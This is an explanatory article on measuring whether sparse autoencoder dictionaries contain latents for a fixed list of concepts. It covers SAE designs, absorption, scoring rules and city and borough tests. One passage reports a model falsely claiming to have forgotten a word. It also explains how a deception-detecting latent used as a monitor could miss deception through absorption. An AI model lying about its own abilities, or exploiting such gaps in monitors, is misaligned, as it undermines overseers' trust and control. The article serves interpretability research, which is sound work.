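# Measuring how completely sparse dictionaries cover a list of known concepts

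## What is a sparse dictionary, and why check it against a list of concepts?

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and rewrites that list at every layer, until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Later layers use the information in activations, but people cannot read it directly because most of the individual numbers respond to many unrelated things. A sparse dictionary breaks activations into more readable parts. It is a learned set of directions, a few of which add up to approximate any given activation. Researchers hope that each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sarcasm. Even if each one does, the dictionary may not have a latent for a particular concept. One way to check is to write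 a list of concepts beforehand and look for a latent that matches each one.

### Directions and superposition

Sparse dictionaries are based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the idea by describing an activation as the sum of the directions for the features present in the input, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the sum for the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

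A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition is the use of these directions to represent more features than the network has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature slightly shifts the readings for others, which is called interference. If every feature is rare, few are present at once and the errors stay tolerable.

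Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, describes the same trade-off. Frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm to the network's accuracy.

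Sparsity may also make it possible to undo the packing. Squeezing a long vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but if most of its entries are zero, the original vector can often be recovered. Sparse dictionary learning tries to recover it.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the model under study. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ latents, where $m$ is much larger than $n$, it computes

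$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{z}) \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

The encoder gives each latent a strength $z_j$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is a penalty on how much of the dictionary is active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0.

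In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Five designs turn up again and again in tests of coverage.

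- ReLU SAEs set negative strengths to zero and penalise the sum of the rest (the L1 norm), which keeps the code sparse but also shrinks the strengths of the latents that do fire.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, keep the $k$ largest strengths on each input and zero the others, so that the penalty becomes unnecessary.
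- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep $k$ latents per input only on average over a batch, so that some inputs can use many latents and others hardly any; after training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each latent, below which its strength becomes zero, and penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths.
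- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the reconstruction term: a small set of latents must rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger set that contains the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The Matryoshka design addresses two faults caused by the pressure for sparsity. Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents divide up one concept, as when separate latents for periods, commas and question marks replace a latent for punctuation. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents the concept there. In a model of children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, its counterpart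 no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

This happens because the loss penalises active latents. Representing "Lily" as both a particular name and a female word takes two active latents. If the "Lily" latent's direction already includes the "female" direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty. So a bigger dictionary can lose a general concept that a smaller one had. Nesting weakens this incentive because the early latents have to reconstruct the input without the specialised ones. It does not eliminate the problem, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges.

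### Why the loss does not tell which concepts are there

The loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity but not whether latents match concepts, so a dictionary can do well on both without learning concepts. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example. A dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the space, but it would reveal no structure.

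More ordinary dictionaries can also learn incorrect directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time, but allowed the dictionary only 5 active latents. A handwritten dictionary with every direction correct had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained dictionary reached 2.73 by blending features that tend to occur together, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

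A common way to report reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the reconstruction captures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, mostly the frequent ones. On real models, explained variance can be misleadingly high for another reason. In some networks, a few abnormally large values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in the other directions.

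Templeton and colleagues found that, with a sensible penalty, dictionaries with lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, and they used the loss to choose their training settings. But when *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. And even if every latent a researcher inspects has a clear meaning, the dictionary may have no latent for the concept the researcher is looking for.

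That gap matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, for treacherous turns and for biding one's time while hiding strength, and they hoped that such latents might one day help to reliably show whether a model is deceiving its users. In one trial they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which its architecture does not permit. When they increased the activation of a latent for internal conflict, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They also warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, because representing lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

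A monitor built on a deception latent can also miss deception. The dictionary may contain only several narrow deception latents and no general one, or its general latent may fail to activate on some examples. In both cases, an inactive latent would look like evidence that there is no deception. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that, because of absorption, a latent that appears to track a behaviour may fail on seemingly arbitrary examples of it. Browsing the existing latents is not enough to find these gaps, so the search has to start from the concept and look for a matching latent.

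### The test in three steps

1. Fix a concept list before looking at the dictionary.
2. Collect examples of each concept, together with examples where the concept is absent, and run them through the model and the dictionary.
3. Apply a containment criterion, the rule that decides whether some latent matches the concept well enough for the dictionary to count as having it.

Coverage is the share of the list that passes:

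$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of listed concepts that meet the containment criterion}}{\text{number of concepts on the list}}$$

Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets for properties they expected a good dictionary to pick out, such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset, they fitted a one-input classifier to every latent and kept the best result. This gave a graded error for each property, which a cut-off would convert into a coverage figure. They said the main weakness of the approach is its strong assumptions about which features are natural. People choose the properties on the list, and the network may use different categories. Researchers also disagree about the criterion for coverage, and changing it can change the score considerably.

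Most criteria use a few standard measures. To illustrate them with a made-up example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens are female names, and that one latent looks like a candidate for the concept "female name".

| | Token is a female name | Token is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 60 | 15 |
| Latent is silent | 40 | 885 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 60 out of 75, or 0.80. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires: 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60)$, or about 0.69. It is high only when precision and recall are both high. Accuracy would be misleading here because a latent that never fired would be right on 90% of the tokens, compared with 94.5% for this one.

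The two faults of sparsity also appear in the table, as low recall. If absorption stops the general latent from firing on "Lily", the "Lily" tokens are among the 40 misses, so recall falls while precision holds. With splitting, each narrow latent can have excellent precision but poor recall, and recovering the concept requires combining several of them.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) takes into account how strongly a latent fires, not just whether it fires. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The latent in the table has an AUROC of about 0.79 if we consider only whether it fires.

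A score like 0.69 is hard to judge alone, because the concept may be difficult to detect in the activations by any method. Researchers usually compare it with the score of a supervised probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression) trained on labelled activations to detect one concept. Because the probe is trained with labels and the dictionary is not, the probe's score gives a rough idea of how well the concept can be detected. Sparse probing trains the same kind of classifier on a dictionary's latents but limits it to $k$ of them, often just one.

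### The model, its activations and its latents

When a concept fails the test, three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the model has learned the concept, which is shown by its answering questions or completing sentences correctly. The second is that the activations carry the concept, which is typically shown by a probe that can read it off at a given layer and position. The third, narrower claim is that a latent is dedicated to the concept, and this is the one a coverage test addresses.

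A dictionary can lack latents for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. This result alone does not show why the others were missing, because the dictionary described one layer in the middle of the network and the model may hold some of its knowledge elsewhere.

In a case from Chanin and colleagues, the dictionary also preserves the information, but not in the latent where someone would look for it. The language model Gemma-2-2B can spell "short", and a probe on its activations detects that the word starts with S. The latent that fires on most words beginning with S does not fire on this one. Instead, a latent for the word "short" supplies the starts-with-S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from the latent, switching the latent off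 no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

A dictionary can also represent a concept with a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that has no latent for New York City but has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. The two firing together would identify the city, but a test for a single dedicated latent would still mark it as missing.

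## When does a dictionary count as containing a concept?

Computing coverage requires turning an imperfect match between latents and labelled examples into a yes or no for each concept. Researchers do this in at least five ways: they compare a latent's direction with a probe's, score the best single latent, score a small group of latents, read a written explanation of what a latent responds to, or change a latent and watch what the model does. These tests can give different results for the same dictionary.

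### A direction close to the probe's

A linear probe is itself a direction $\mathbf{p}$: it classifies an activation by how far the activation extends along $\mathbf{p}$. The cheapest test simply compares directions. For latent $j$, with encoder or decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_j$, the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{v}_j\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|}$$

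is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The dictionary has the concept if some latent exceeds a chosen threshold. Chanin and colleagues used the encoder version to look for latents that track the first letter of a word, and for each letter one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly from the rest. But they used the comparison only to pick candidates, and then measured how well each candidate classified words.

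Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Activations in a language model cluster around a common average direction. A latent whose encoder direction lay close to that average would fire on nearly everything, so training for sparsity pushes encoder directions almost perpendicular to it. Zhang and Wang conclude that encoder directions cannot reliably line up with meanings. If so, a low encoder cosine is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

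Comparing decoder directions can also easily overstate how well a dictionary covers a concept. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent dictionary on synthetic data in which one feature was present in 25% of inputs and a second, present in 5%, occurred only alongside the first. The latent for the first feature learned a perfect decoder direction but did not activate when the second feature was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs containing the first feature, which a comparison of decoder directions would not reveal.

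Zhang and Wang found a related pattern in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One latent fired around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, but in a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times, only 7 of those firings coincided. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where several latents write nearly the same direction, each in its own context. Of the pairs they examined with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. One of these latents can pass the decoder test for a concept but not fire on most of the concept's occurrences.

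Cosine similarity also ignores how strongly a latent fires. The latent for the word "short" supplies the starts-with-S direction when the general S latent does not fire. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S is only 0.12, so most thresholds would exclude it. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent would, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

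### The best single latent

The second rule looks at what latents do on labelled examples. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it down for image models, and it works the same way for text. Let $\mathbf{y}$ record which examples contain the concept, and let $\mathbf{b}_j$ record which examples make latent $j$ fire. The best match is

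$$j^* = \arg\max_j F_1(\mathbf{y}, \mathbf{b}_j),$$

and the concept is present if the F1 of latent $j^*$ reaches a threshold. Others use AUROC in place of F1.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 tokens, 400 of them positives. Latent A fires on 250 of the positives and on 10 negatives. Latent B fires on 100 positives that A misses and on nothing else.

| What counts as a "yes" | Positives found | Negatives wrongly included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
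|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 250 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| B fires | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A or B fires | 350 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| A and B both fire | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold is an F1 of 0.8 and A is the best latent in the dictionary, the concept counts as absent. With an AUROC threshold of 0.8 instead, A would pass with 0.81, even when scored only on whether it fires.

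The disagreement grows when a concept is rare, because AUROC depends on the rates of firing on positives and negatives, not on how many negatives there are. A latent that fires on all 400 positives and on 960 of the 9,600 negatives has an AUROC of 0.95 but an F1 of only 0.45. Fewer than 30% of its firings are correct, so it would be nearly useless as an alarm for the concept.

A high F1 can mislead too. The general latent for words that start with S scores 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, even though it does not activate on "short". Klotz and colleagues worry that a latent may also match a label because it tracks something that tends to appear alongside the concept, such as the background of a photograph. To check, they make pairs of images that differ in one attribute and see whether the matched latents switch on or off accordingly. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one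 may also match by chance.

The result also depends on what counts as firing. Most tests count any activation above zero. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all on references to the bridge, whereas weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. A test with a cut-off of zero will count all of those other references as errors and may reject a latent that would do well with a higher cut-off.

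Klotz and colleagues deliberately keep the cut-off at zero. They regard a latent as insufficiently disentangled if it means one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly, and they want such latents to lower the score. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue instead that if a latent responds to two concepts at clearly different strengths, its strength can still be used to tell them apart. They measure this with the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of strengths for different concepts, which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. Over the 14 topic classes of the DBpedia dataset, the average distance was 0.405 for the raw units of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. Because this score is an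 average over latents, it can rise without any particular concept gaining a latent of its own, so it cannot replace a test of coverage.

### A small group of latents

In the worked example, A and B look like the two halves of a split concept. A rule that allows groups would treat them as one detector, which says "yes" if either fires:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_S = \bigvee_{j \in S} \mathbf{b}_j, \qquad |S| \le k, \qquad F_1(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}_S) \ge \tau.$$

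Here $\bigvee$ means "or", $k$ is the maximum group size and $\tau$ is the threshold. The pair scores 0.92, so at $\tau = 0.8$ the concept that previously counted as absent now counts as present, even though the dictionary is the same.

Klotz and colleagues build the group greedily, adding at each step the latent that best accounts for the positive examples not yet covered. Chanin and colleagues train a sparse probe on $k$ latents, then on $k+1$, and count the concept as split if the extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose that threshold after inspecting cases where a real split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

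Latents can also be combined with "and" instead of "or". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a group as active only when every member fires. Under that definition the pair A and B scores zero, since they never fire together. Yet some concepts need "and". Klotz and colleagues motivate their groups with the example of a striped belly, which a dictionary might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Their algorithm joins latents with "or", so a group of those two would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. The two broader latents that together would identify New York City also need to be joined with "and". A sparse probe can learn either combination, because it weights and adds the latents before applying a cut-off.

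A group can pass by enumerating individual words. If the rule allows enough latents for words like "short", "small" and "seven", the group will cover the words in the test set that start with S, even though nothing in it represents the letter. Keeping $k$ small limits this, and so does testing on words that weren't used to choose the group.

Allowing groups of latents to match a concept also creates more opportunities for a chance fit. Zhang and colleagues use the number of possible neuron sets as an upper limit on how many concepts a dictionary could distinguish. By their formula, 16,384 latents yield about 134 million groups of one or two, which is a large theoretical capacity but also gives a test many candidates that could fit by luck.

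*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that when the meaning of an input changes in a controlled way, the set of active latents does not change as a human account of the concepts would suggest. The evidence concerns the whole active set, not groups of latents chosen to match a label, but it still weakens the assumption that one can identify an input's concepts from its active latents.

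### A written explanation that names the concept

Many concepts have no labelled dataset. For these, a researcher can collect text on which a latent fires strongly, ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and count the concept as present if the description names it. Templeton and colleagues did this for named things. They took the five latents most active at the end of a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and a human rater judged the explanations of those latents.

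An explanation based on a latent's strong firings can show that the concept is present when the latent fires, but it gives much less information about whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say the second property was harder to measure, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias and because a latent may represent something narrower than its examples reveal. As a basic check, they gave the Golden Gate Bridge latent the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. It fired strongly each time, but an absorbed concept could easily pass a check like this.

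The explanation may also be wrong. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which suggests that it represents typos. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on misspellings in English prose. Templeton and colleagues settled on "errors in code", and suspected that many other latents represent other kinds of error. If they had stopped at the first example, anyone using their label to measure coverage would have counted typos among the dictionary's concepts.

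An explanation can be tested by asking a language model to use it to predict where the latent fires. Zhang and Wang illustrate a flaw in this test with an imaginary latent that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so the explanation "Socrates" scores perfectly because the model correctly predicts that the latent never fires. Zhang and Wang instead give the model three passages with low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them. In a trial on 80 synthetic latents, they compared each correct explanation with one that swapped the medium and high cases. Their method picked the correct one all 80 times, compared with at most 22 for methods that ask only whether the latent fires. The trial is biased towards ranking, because those other methods cannot detect a swap between two passages that both make the latent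 fire.

The search can also miss things. If the relevant latent is the sixth most active, or fires on "Richard" and not on the final token, the rater never sees it. A more fundamental problem is that describing a latent is a different task from finding a latent for a given concept. Zhang and colleagues describe a latent that covers all examples of tigers and all examples of cars. A search that starts from "tiger" finds it, but someone who starts from the latent has to describe it as "tigers and cars", and a rater could reasonably decide either way about whether that matches "tiger".

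### A change in the model's behaviour

The last rule asks whether the model's output depends on the latent as it would on the concept. Let $m$ be some measure of behaviour. A researcher runs the model, sets the latent's strength to a chosen value $v$, and records

$$\Delta m_j = m(z_j \leftarrow v) - m(z_j).$$

Setting $v$ to zero (ablation) removes the latent's contribution, and setting it unusually high or low (steering) pushes the model towards or away from the concept. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues define $m$ as the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong letters.

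Steering produces some of the most striking evidence that latents represent what researchers think they do. When Templeton and colleagues raised the code-error latent to three times its maximum activation, the model produced a false error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times the maximum on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Raising a latent for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The first and third trials test the interpretations on inputs other than the examples that suggested them, because the code-error latent would not normally be active on a correct program, nor the addition latent on a function that multiplies.

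Even so, a latent can influence the right behaviour without being dedicated to the concept. Removing the "short" latent damages the model's ability to say that "short" starts with S, so it would count as a latent for S if this effect were the only criterion. Zhang and Wang injected the decoder direction of each of two determiner latents in Pythia-160M at places where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the model's score for the same target token by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average), although the latents normally fire in different contexts. Interventions like these measure a latent's effect, so a separate test is needed to establish when it fires.

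A latent can also fail the test even though it detects the concept. By layer 17, Gemma-2-2B has already copied information about a word's first letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. Changes at the word's position have little effect after that, so a latent there could detect the letter perfectly and still fail. Changing a latent will also have no effect if the model does not need the concept for the chosen task.

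The kind of intervention matters too. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while preserving the others, and scored each attempt by the loss of accuracy on the target minus the average loss on the rest. When they removed the relevant units completely, the dictionary beat the model's raw units in only 19 of 40 comparisons, so this method alone would have shown no advantage for the dictionary. When they instead reduced each activation according to the probability that the target concept had produced it, the dictionary won 38 of 40.

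### How narrow or broad may the match be?

None of the five rules specifies how closely a latent's scope must match the concept's. In a footnote, Templeton and colleagues consider whether a latent for mid-20th-century physicists counts as one for Richard Feynman. They count it, though only just, if its explanation mentions these physicists and adds "especially" Feynman, but not if the explanation says "such as" Feynman. They say most cases were much clearer, but a borderline verdict can depend on one word that a language model happened to choose.

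Zhang and colleagues offer a more exact vocabulary. They treat a concept as the set of all its examples and distinguish three levels of match:

- Detection requires the latent, or group, to fire on every example of the concept. It may fire on other things as well.
- Separation also requires that it fire on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation requires the region where it fires to fit the concept closely in the whole space of activations, including parts where no data fell.

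Suppose a dictionary has a latent for physicists that fires on every mention of Feynman. This latent detects Feynman but doesn't distinguish him from other physicists. Detection alone is a weak standard, because a latent that fired on everything would detect every concept on any list.

The opposite problem arises when latents are narrower than the concept. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". The letter is covered only by the two together, and F1 jumps when a sparse probe can use two latents instead of one. Chanin and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and the pair may be more useful than a single latent for some purposes. However, a single-latent test could mark the concept missing if the list has one entry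 for "L", while the same dictionary could score two out of two if the list has separate entries for lowercase and capital.

Larger dictionaries tend to make the problem worse. Templeton and colleagues saw one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the list contains only "San Francisco", the best single latent may score lower as the dictionary grows, even though the larger dictionary describes the city in more detail.

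Some mismatches may be unavoidable. A latent in a ReLU SAE divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and fires on one side. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single such latent can separate a concept only if some flat boundary puts all of the concept on one side and everything else on the other. A group of latents joined by "and" can enclose a region, but only a convex one, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If examples of other things lie between small-"l" words and capital-"L" words, no such group can separate the letter, however large the dictionary. A group joined by "or" might be able to. These results concern which latents could exist, and training may not find them.

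### Why compare the score with a probe?

A fixed threshold such as 0.8 ignores differences in how easy concepts are to detect. Suppose a probe trained on the same activations as in the worked example reaches an F1 of 0.95. Latent A scores 0.76, about 80% of that, so the activations carry information about the concept that no single latent captures. For another concept, the best latent might also score 0.76 while the probe reaches only 0.78. Even a classifier trained on the labels then misses the threshold, perhaps because the labels are noisy or the model has not computed the concept by that layer. Marking both concepts "absent" would count them equally against the dictionary, even though its best latent nearly matches the probe on the second.

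A fair comparison uses the same activations and the same held-out examples for the probe and the latent. Chanin and colleagues, for instance, trained their probes on 80% of the words and scored both probes and latents on the remaining 20%.

The probe's score is still only a rough ceiling. A probe trained on few labels may do worse than the activations allow. It may also learn a shortcut that works only in the dataset, and a latent that tracked the real concept would then score lower because it differs from the probe. A linear probe also cannot use information that no single direction captures, though an "or" of several latents sometimes can. Chanin and colleagues note that even a perfect probe does not guarantee that the model uses the information the probe detects.

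### Completeness as a mapping

The ideal behind all these rules, which the research had mostly left unstated, is a dictionary with a unit for every concept. Zhang and Wang try to define this ideal. They start from a set $C$ of concepts worth explaining and a set $U$ of units to explain them with, and ask what would make $U$ a good set of "atomic interpretable units". They call a unit atomic if an explanation can use it directly without breaking it down further.

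They derive five requirements. No two units should represent the same concept, and no unit should represent several. Every concept should have a unit, and no unit should go unused. Finally, only a few units should be active on any one input, because nobody can make sense of an explanation with a thousand terms. The requirement that every concept have a unit is completeness. In mathematical terms, the mapping from units to concepts is surjective:

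$$\forall c \in C \;\; \exists u \in U : u \mapsto c.$$

A coverage test checks this condition for a finite list of concepts from $C$. The definition leaves open when a unit $u$ represents a concept $c$, written $u \mapsto c$, and the five rules above give competing answers. $C$ also depends on the level of detail. Zhang and Wang suppose that each layer has some appropriate number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than that must omit some concepts or represent several with the same latent, while a larger one will have dead or duplicate latents.

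Zhang and Wang acknowledge that, for language models, "neither $C$ nor the concept–unit relation is exhaustively observed". They think the true set could still be inferred in principle if the dictionary's size were close to the real number of concepts and its latents were at a level of detail that people could verify. Both conditions are hard to confirm for any particular dictionary, and Zhang and Wang have verified neither.

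In practice, researchers use reconstruction as a stand-in for completeness, which doesn't require a list. But in a synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with about the same explained variance recovered very different shares of the true features, which suggests that reconstruction is a poor substitute. A list covers only part of $C$, but it does test for concepts.

### Concepts that are not single directions

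The concepts so far are either present or absent, but some concepts have values that come in an order. Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday, for example, and the days form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including days, colours, years and temperatures. At layer 19, the activations for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. They call such a shape a manifold, although they concede that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The shapes do affect the model's behaviour. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

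What would it mean for a dictionary to contain a shape like that? Their strictest answer requires a small, fixed group of latents $S$ that reconstructs every point $\mathbf{x}$ on the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{j\in S} z_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{M}, \qquad |S| \le k_{\mathcal{M}}.$$

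The limit $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ caps the number of latents in the group at roughly the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The alternative is tiling, where different latents cover different stretches of the shape. Shattering is the extreme form of tiling, where the stretches hardly overlap. For example, each day might have its own latent, with none for the week as a whole. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap and no compact group accounts for the whole shape.

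Capture is possible under the right conditions. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, four present at a time, TopK dictionaries came closest to it when they used about four active latents, and did worse with more or fewer. To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what remained. Accuracy kept improving until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept's shape occupied, then levelled off. This did not look like compact capture, and they classify the result as dilution.

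Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping stretches of a shape. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A dictionary might therefore have no latent for 1987 but have one for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, which together identify it. Someone testing for 1987 with the single-latent rule would report it missing, and so would someone who combined latents only with "or".

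Days of the week show the reverse problem. The dictionaries had latents selective for particular days, so a list of seven days could score well, and the seven latents joined by "or" could pass as "day of the week". Neither result would show that the dictionary represents the order of the days. F1 measures only how well the latents identify examples of a category, so it would be the same if the seven latents were unrelated. A test for the cycle has to check whether the latents' activation strengths, taken together, place Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday.

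That still requires finding the group. Comparing decoder directions does not work well, because latents that cover different parts of the same shape need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with statistics on which latents fire together and which exclude one another. These statistics separated the latents for days, colours and temperature, but Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround. Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the statistics, so the search may miss a group that the dictionary does contain.

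## What do tests on cities, elements and other named things show?

Named things suit a coverage test because people agree on what belongs on a list of chemical elements or London boroughs, and a text search gives a rough count of how often each name occurs. A researcher can therefore check which entries have latents and look for a pattern in the ones that don't. Templeton and colleagues did both with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, starting by asking whether every major world city had a latent.

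### Counting the boroughs of London

They followed the same procedure for every concept:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the name, and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents with the strongest activations and have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a human rater read the five explanations. The concept counts as present if one of them specifically names it, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent responds to.

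The words "some subset" make the rule lenient towards narrow latents. For example, the largest dictionary has eleven San Francisco latents, and an explanation of any one of them could be enough for the city to count as covered. The rule is stricter on broad latents, as in the borderline case of Feynman. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents, so coverage under this rule can rise even where the F1 of the best single latent falls.

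Coverage rose with dictionary size. Some of the new latents represented concepts that the smallest dictionary had missed, rather than finer versions of old ones. For example, among the latents related to San Francisco, the two larger dictionaries had a group for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

Even so, the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 London boroughs, although the model could name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues take this to suggest that the model contains many more features than they found, and that larger dictionaries may extract them.

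That reading assumes that the model has a separate direction for each borough it represents. The model might instead represent Ealing by combining directions for west London, suburbs and local government. A big enough dictionary could still learn an Ealing latent, because training favors using one active latent over three. But that latent would be a by-product of the dictionary's size, and its absence from a smaller dictionary would not mean that the smaller one had missed a direction in the model.

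### Common concepts get latents first

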